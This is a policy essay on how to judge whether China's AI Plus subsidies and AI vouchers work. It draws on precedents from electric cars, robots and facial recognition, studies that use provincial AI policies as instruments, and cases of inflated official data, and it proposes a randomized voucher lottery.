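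The number of programs doesn't show how good they were. The researchers counted registrations, and their software for sorting programs by type of customer was right about 72% of the time. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* notes that hardware and software problems still limited automated camera systems.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that the technology worked for the police. Police bought more facial recognition after local unrest. Weather that usually makes unrest more likely had less effect on unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. Firms that won contracts in places with recent unrest produced about ten more software programs within two years, an increase of 48.6%, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

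By the usual measures, this was a great success, since the buyer got what it wanted and its suppliers developed new products and found foreign customers. But the people under the cameras lost some of their ability to protest, and they lost more of it when the system worked better. An evaluator who asked only the police and the suppliers would miss this harm. The same problem can arise with less political systems, such as tenant-screening software that unfairly rejects some applicants.

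### Which conditions mattered?

Five conditions might explain these successes. They apply to AI to different degrees.

| Condition | Electric cars | Industrial robots | Facial recognition | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers spend their own money | Yes, for most of the price | Probably, for much of the price | No, police spend public money | Partly with vouchers, seldom in public offices |
| Suppliers compete | Yes | Yes, including foreign makers | Yes | Yes |
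| Foreign customers buy | Yes, in large numbers | Unclear | Yes, from some firms | Yes for models, less for custom systems |
| Buyers can see quality | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Depends on the task |
| Subsidies fall over time | Yes, on a published schedule | Unclear | No clear sign | Seldom on a published schedule |

Three successes can't prove that any condition matters, because failures may have met it too. For example, suppliers competed to sell DeepSeek machines to government offices, but repeat orders were rare. Facial recognition spread even though buyers weren't spending their own money, so spending their own money isn't essential if buyers have a strong reason to want the product to work.

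Visible quality is the most convincing of the five, because competition helps only when buyers can tell which supplier is better. A driver soon notices a car's short range, and a factory manager notices a robot that drops parts. But a hospital director who asks no questions at a demonstration is unlikely to notice a wrong diagnosis.

How easily buyers can spot an AI system's faults varies a great deal between tasks. A programmer can run the code that a model writes, and a shop can check whether its assistant quotes the right price. But a small clinic may never learn that an assistant left an allergy out of a patient's record, and security is hard for almost any buyer to judge. The case for a voucher with few conditions is therefore strongest where users soon discover mistakes and the mistakes do little damage.

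Foreign sales are useful evidence because foreign buyers don't receive the local voucher. BYD's exports rose from 0.4 million vehicles in 2024 to over a million in 2025, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, which also says competition at home pushed Chinese carmakers abroad. Exports get some help from tax rebates, which the government will cut from 13% to 9% in April 2027. Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association wrote that export growth depends on supply chains and technology, not tax incentives, according to Xinhua. He also expects growth in all vehicle exports to slow to about 10% in 2027 (Chen, 2026, *China's NEV exports surge 144.7% in Oct*), so slower growth after the rebate cut wouldn't by itself prove him wrong.

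Some AI suppliers can pass a similar test. Singer notes in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that Alibaba's Qwen model has become popular with leading companies in Silicon Valley. A supplier that adapts models for Chinese county offices can't easily sell the result abroad, but a city could still ask what share of the supplier's income comes from unsubsidized customers.

Cutting a subsidy gradually gives suppliers time to prepare to sell without it. In April 2020 the Chinese government announced its subsidy cuts for private electric cars up to 2022, according to GlobalData's *China will end EV subsidies after 30% cuts in 2022*. A city could publish a similar schedule for AI vouchers, lowering a 50% refund to 40% in the second year and 28% in the third before ending it. The schedule is needed even when prices fall, as they have for using AI models. Lower prices shrink a percentage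 refund in yuan, but its effect on a buyer's choice depends mainly on the percentage.

### Will AI Plus work?

Sheehan set out the cases for and against AI Plus in September 2025. Apart from the shortage of public and private money, he saw two obstacles. Investors had lost trust in the government after erratic and unfriendly policy between 2018 and 2023, and AI was much harder to adopt than the services that spread under Internet Plus. A nail salon could join an existing platform and start taking payments, but a factory that wants AI has to change how it works and may need specialised help.

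His case in favour starts with Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, which are richer than most places and home to many of the AI companies. These cities could work out the problems and show private firms elsewhere that AI pays. China's factories are also close to its robot makers, so a developer can try a machine on a production line, fix it and try again quickly.

AI Plus could also help in ways that need little money. It gives officials some political cover for experiments that fail. The plan also calls for copyright rules suited to AI development and for opening up publicly funded copyrighted material, which could give developers more training data. Sheehan thinks AI for science might matter most, but says he doesn't know what holds it back.

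On balance, he expected AI Plus to disappoint. Private investment has since rebounded, which weakens part of his argument, but the rest still holds. He thinks plans like this have most of their effect in the first two years or so, which for AI Plus would end around August 2027.

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, change an economy slowly because many industries have to train people and adapt their institutions before they can use the technology well. In his view, China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is weaker at spreading new technology than at developing it. Sheehan, by contrast, thinks that China has spread technology very well over the past 20 years, but that the old policies won't work as well in current conditions.

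Sheehan also thinks China has a decent chance of spreading AI through its economy within five to ten years, perhaps faster than the United States. He would attribute this to an economic recovery, easier technology and determined entrepreneurs. If he is right, even a 90% penetration rate in 2030 wouldn't show that AI Plus worked.

Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, accepts that the plan could fail because money is short, cities waste it by copying one another, or the technology runs into unexpected limits. But he thinks rapid success would be harder for the government to manage. A student who chooses a subject at 18 could find the field transformed by graduation at 22. If many graduates with good science degrees couldn't find work, the government would face a threat to social stability as well as an economic problem.

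Officials have noticed the risk to jobs, and the AI Plus document calls for assessments of AI's effects on employment. Taxi drivers in Wuhan have protested against Baidu's robotaxis. Singer acknowledges that AI could also create many new jobs. An evaluation should therefore track workers as well as firms. If a subsidised firm doubles its output and stops hiring graduates, a penetration rate reflects the firm's success but not the loss of graduate jobs.

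### Counting communities

Support for one-person companies shows how a count can grow faster than results. The number of communities for these companies rose from about 90 to more than 800 between March and August 2026, yet in a survey of over 1,500 founders that a Hangzhou community released in April, 52.4% were still testing whether their product or service had a market, according to Xinhua.

That doesn't mean the companies were failing. New businesses need time to find customers, and most of the communities opened after the survey. The respondents may also differ from founders elsewhere. The same answer from the same people a year later would be more worrying, so the community should survey them again, including those who have given up.

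Individual success stories can hide the same gap. Xinhua describes a Hangzhou founder, Zhang Qianchao, whose 80 AI agents help him produce more than 2,000 new hat designs a month. He has received orders from Europe and the United States, but the number of designs doesn't show whether he makes a profit. Gao Ming's income is a better sign. He is based in Chongqing and earned more than 600,000 yuan within a few months, about half of it from projects that his community had obtained from larger companies and divided into small assignments. To judge the community's contribution, an evaluator would need to know whether the companies come back without official encouragement, and what Gao would have earned on his own.

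Asking founders about their problems can reveal cheaper ways to help them than a subsidy. Computing is now the largest fixed expense for one-person companies, but only one in five founders spends more than $200 a month on it. A 50% refund on a $200 bill saves $100, which is useful but probably worth less than one good customer. One founder had to show that three people in charge had paid social insurance through his company before he could apply for an internet business licence. A solo founder would need to hire at least two people to qualify. Relaxing that rule would help solo founders without any subsidy.

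Evaluators shouldn't rely on officials' own figures to judge whether the subsidy worked. Wei (2026), in *Just how far are China's local officials going falsifying performance data*, reports that the city of Nanning inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan. State-owned companies paid for land they had received free, and the city then returned their money as compensation. Officials did this with one plot as many as 18 times. In Gansu province, a district described a landscaping project as flood and pollution control to obtain 55.95 million yuan from treasury bonds. Beijing chose to publicise these cases, so they don't show how common such falsification is. But officials could inflate a count of AI communities or agents much more easily than city revenue.

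### Estimating AI's effect from local policies

Researchers have tried to measure AI's effect on Chinese firms with statistics. They can't simply compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, because a well-run company may be more likely both to adopt AI and to grow. Two studies therefore use the number of AI policies in each province. If more policies lead local firms to use more AI, and affect their output in no other way, the researchers can estimate AI's effect as

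effect of AI = (change in output linked to policies) ÷ (change in AI use linked to policies)

Wang and Wu (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations*, apply this method to about 1,800 Chinese start-ups between 2011 and 2020. They measure AI by counting the job advertisements, WeChat posts and news reports that mention it, and output by counting software copyrights and product trademarks. In their ordinary comparison, a firm one standard deviation higher on the AI measure registered about one more software product the next year, against an average of nine.

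AI helped firms that used the lean start-up method, which involves building prototypes and testing them with customers. Firms that used more AI without this method could end up with fewer new products. Firms strong in both AI and the lean start-up method also took about 45 fewer days than the usual 180 to develop a product.

Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, study more than 3,000 listed companies from 2016 to 2022. Their AI measure combines AI words in annual reports, AI-related assets and the share of job advertisements that mention AI skills. They also use patents to measure how far AI has already entered each technical field. AI was linked to higher productivity mainly in fields where it was well established, and could be linked to lower productivity where it wasn't. The differences between the fields with the least and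 most established AI were small, at 2% to 3% of a standard deviation.

The method fails if policies change what firms report. Suppose a province offers money to AI companies. Firms respond by adding AI to job titles and annual reports, which raises their average AI score by ten points, although they use no more AI than before. If registered software helps them qualify, they also register an average of two extra programs each. The formula then gives 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2 programs per point of AI, when the true effect is zero. If firms inflated only their AI scores and their output was measured accurately, the estimate would instead understate any real benefit.

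This kind of relabelling is plausible. When a tax cut depended on research spending, about a quarter of what Chinese firms reported as research was other spending they had relabelled. Rech, Musa and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments*, warn that government pressure can lead companies to adopt AI symbolically or rebrand what they already do. Measures based on AI words may therefore reflect why firms mention AI rather than how well they use it. Adding AI words and AI patents to financial data did help the researchers predict which companies would get into financial trouble, but this does not show that firms using those words use AI well.

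Both studies included a check on the method. Wang and Wu found no link between the policies and new products among firms that showed no sign of AI. However, a firm that put AI in a job title to get a subsidy would count as an adopter, so this check leaves out the firms most likely to cause the problem. Zeng and colleagues' check is better because it includes firms that only mentioned AI in their reports, but it excludes any that listed AI assets or jobs. Wang and Wu also showed that their AI measure rises with AI patents, but Rech and colleagues point out that local governments subsidise those patents too.

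Policies might also affect firms directly, since a province that promotes AI may at the same time buy more from local companies or improve their internet connections. If the policies raise measured AI only slightly, dividing by that small change makes even a modest side effect look like a large benefit of AI. This could help explain why the policy-based estimates in Zeng and colleagues are 10 to 20 times larger than their ordinary ones. They take the gap as a sign that the ordinary estimates are too low, which is possible if their AI measure contains a lot of error. Wang and Wu found a similar gap but are more cautious, discussing only the direction of their policy-based estimates.

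Counting policies is a crude measure of support because a speech turned into a policy document counts as much as a billion-yuan fund. Two studies that used different databases and covered overlapping periods found 3,231 and 1,343 AI policies.

The more believable finding is that AI's benefits depend on how a firm works and what field it is in. False reporting could distort this result too, but two studies with different firms and measures reached similar conclusions. The finding also fits Ding's argument about skills and institutions. A city could respond by helping firms test products with customers or by concentrating its money where AI already works well. But the data end in 2020 and 2022, so they can't show whether today's models need the same preparation.

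### A lottery for vouchers

A city could learn more about whether its vouchers work from one well-designed trial than from thousands of policy documents. When more eligible firms apply than it can fund, it should choose the winners by lottery. Winners and losers will then be alike on average, even in ways that are hard to measure, such as management quality, so any large difference between them later is likely to come from the voucher.

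Suppose 2,000 firms apply for a voucher and 1,000 win one. An independent team checks both groups while the vouchers are in force and again a year after the payments end.

| Firms using AI for real work | Winners | Losers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the voucher is in force | 800 | 500 | 300 |
| A year after payments end | 600 | 520 | 80 |

The city could truthfully report that 800 subsidised firms used AI, but about 500 of them would have used it anyway, and a year after the payments end the voucher accounts for only 80 additional users. If the city paid 40 million yuan in total, it spent 50,000 yuan per subsidised user but 500,000 per lasting additional user. The scheme might still be worthwhile if those firms gained a lot or taught others, but 500,000 yuan is the figure to compare with other uses of the money.

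The team should compare all winners with all losers, including winners that never claimed the voucher. Comparing only the firms that used it would bring back the original problem, because better-run firms might be more likely to claim it. Losers also need to go without the voucher until the last check. If the city gives it to them after a year, later checks will have no unsubsidised group for comparison.

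The team should choose measures that suit the AI's purpose. It could compare faulty parts in factories, time spent on invoices in offices and sales in tax records. For written work, reviewers could judge samples without knowing which firms had won the subsidy. The team should also record hiring, dismissals and pay. It should ask customers about mistakes too, because an AI that wrongly refuses refunds can raise a firm's profits.

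Firms with and without the subsidy need to report safety incidents in the same way. If only winners had to report, the subsidy would appear to cause incidents because those at other firms went unrecorded. The team could pay every firm a small fee for its records and make some unannounced checks in case firms hide leaks.

A trial needs many more firms to detect a change in rare harms than a change in AI use. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in AI use from 45% to 55%, it needs about 390 firms in each group. For the same chance of detecting a rise in serious incidents from 2% to 3%, it needs about 3,800 in each group. A single district is unlikely to have that many applicants, so cities would have to combine their results. They should also test a sample of the installed systems by attacking them, because a weakness can exist for years before anyone exploits it.

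A subsidy lottery among firms in one city can miss effects that spread between them. Comparing winners with losers will overstate the benefit to the economy if winners take customers from losers, and understate it if losers learn from winners. Such learning is one of the main reasons to subsidise adoption. To measure both effects, the city could fund many firms in some randomly chosen industrial parks and few in others. If unfunded firms do better in the heavily funded parks, they are probably learning from the funded firms.

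Suppliers' behaviour is harder to test, because a company designs its product for the whole market. A vendor won't weaken its security for a few hundred voucher holders if most of its customers pay full price. Provinces could test this by drawing lots to decide which cities start a scheme first, or which ones require a security test before payment. Officials normally choose pilot cities themselves and tend to prefer places likely to succeed, so the pilot results overstate how well the policy would work elsewhere.

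Some officials will object that a lottery may refuse money to the best applicant. They could first exclude firms that clearly don't qualify and fund a few outstanding projects separately, leaving those projects out of the comparison. If they insist on scoring everyone, an evaluator can compare firms just above and just below the cut-off, as one of the studies of Innofund did. This comparison shows the effect only on borderline applicants, but they are the firms a slightly larger or smaller budget would affect.

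Before the draw, the city should publish its measures and the result that would lead it to end the scheme. Otherwise, officials with 80 lasting users and a disappointing budget could go back to reporting the 800.
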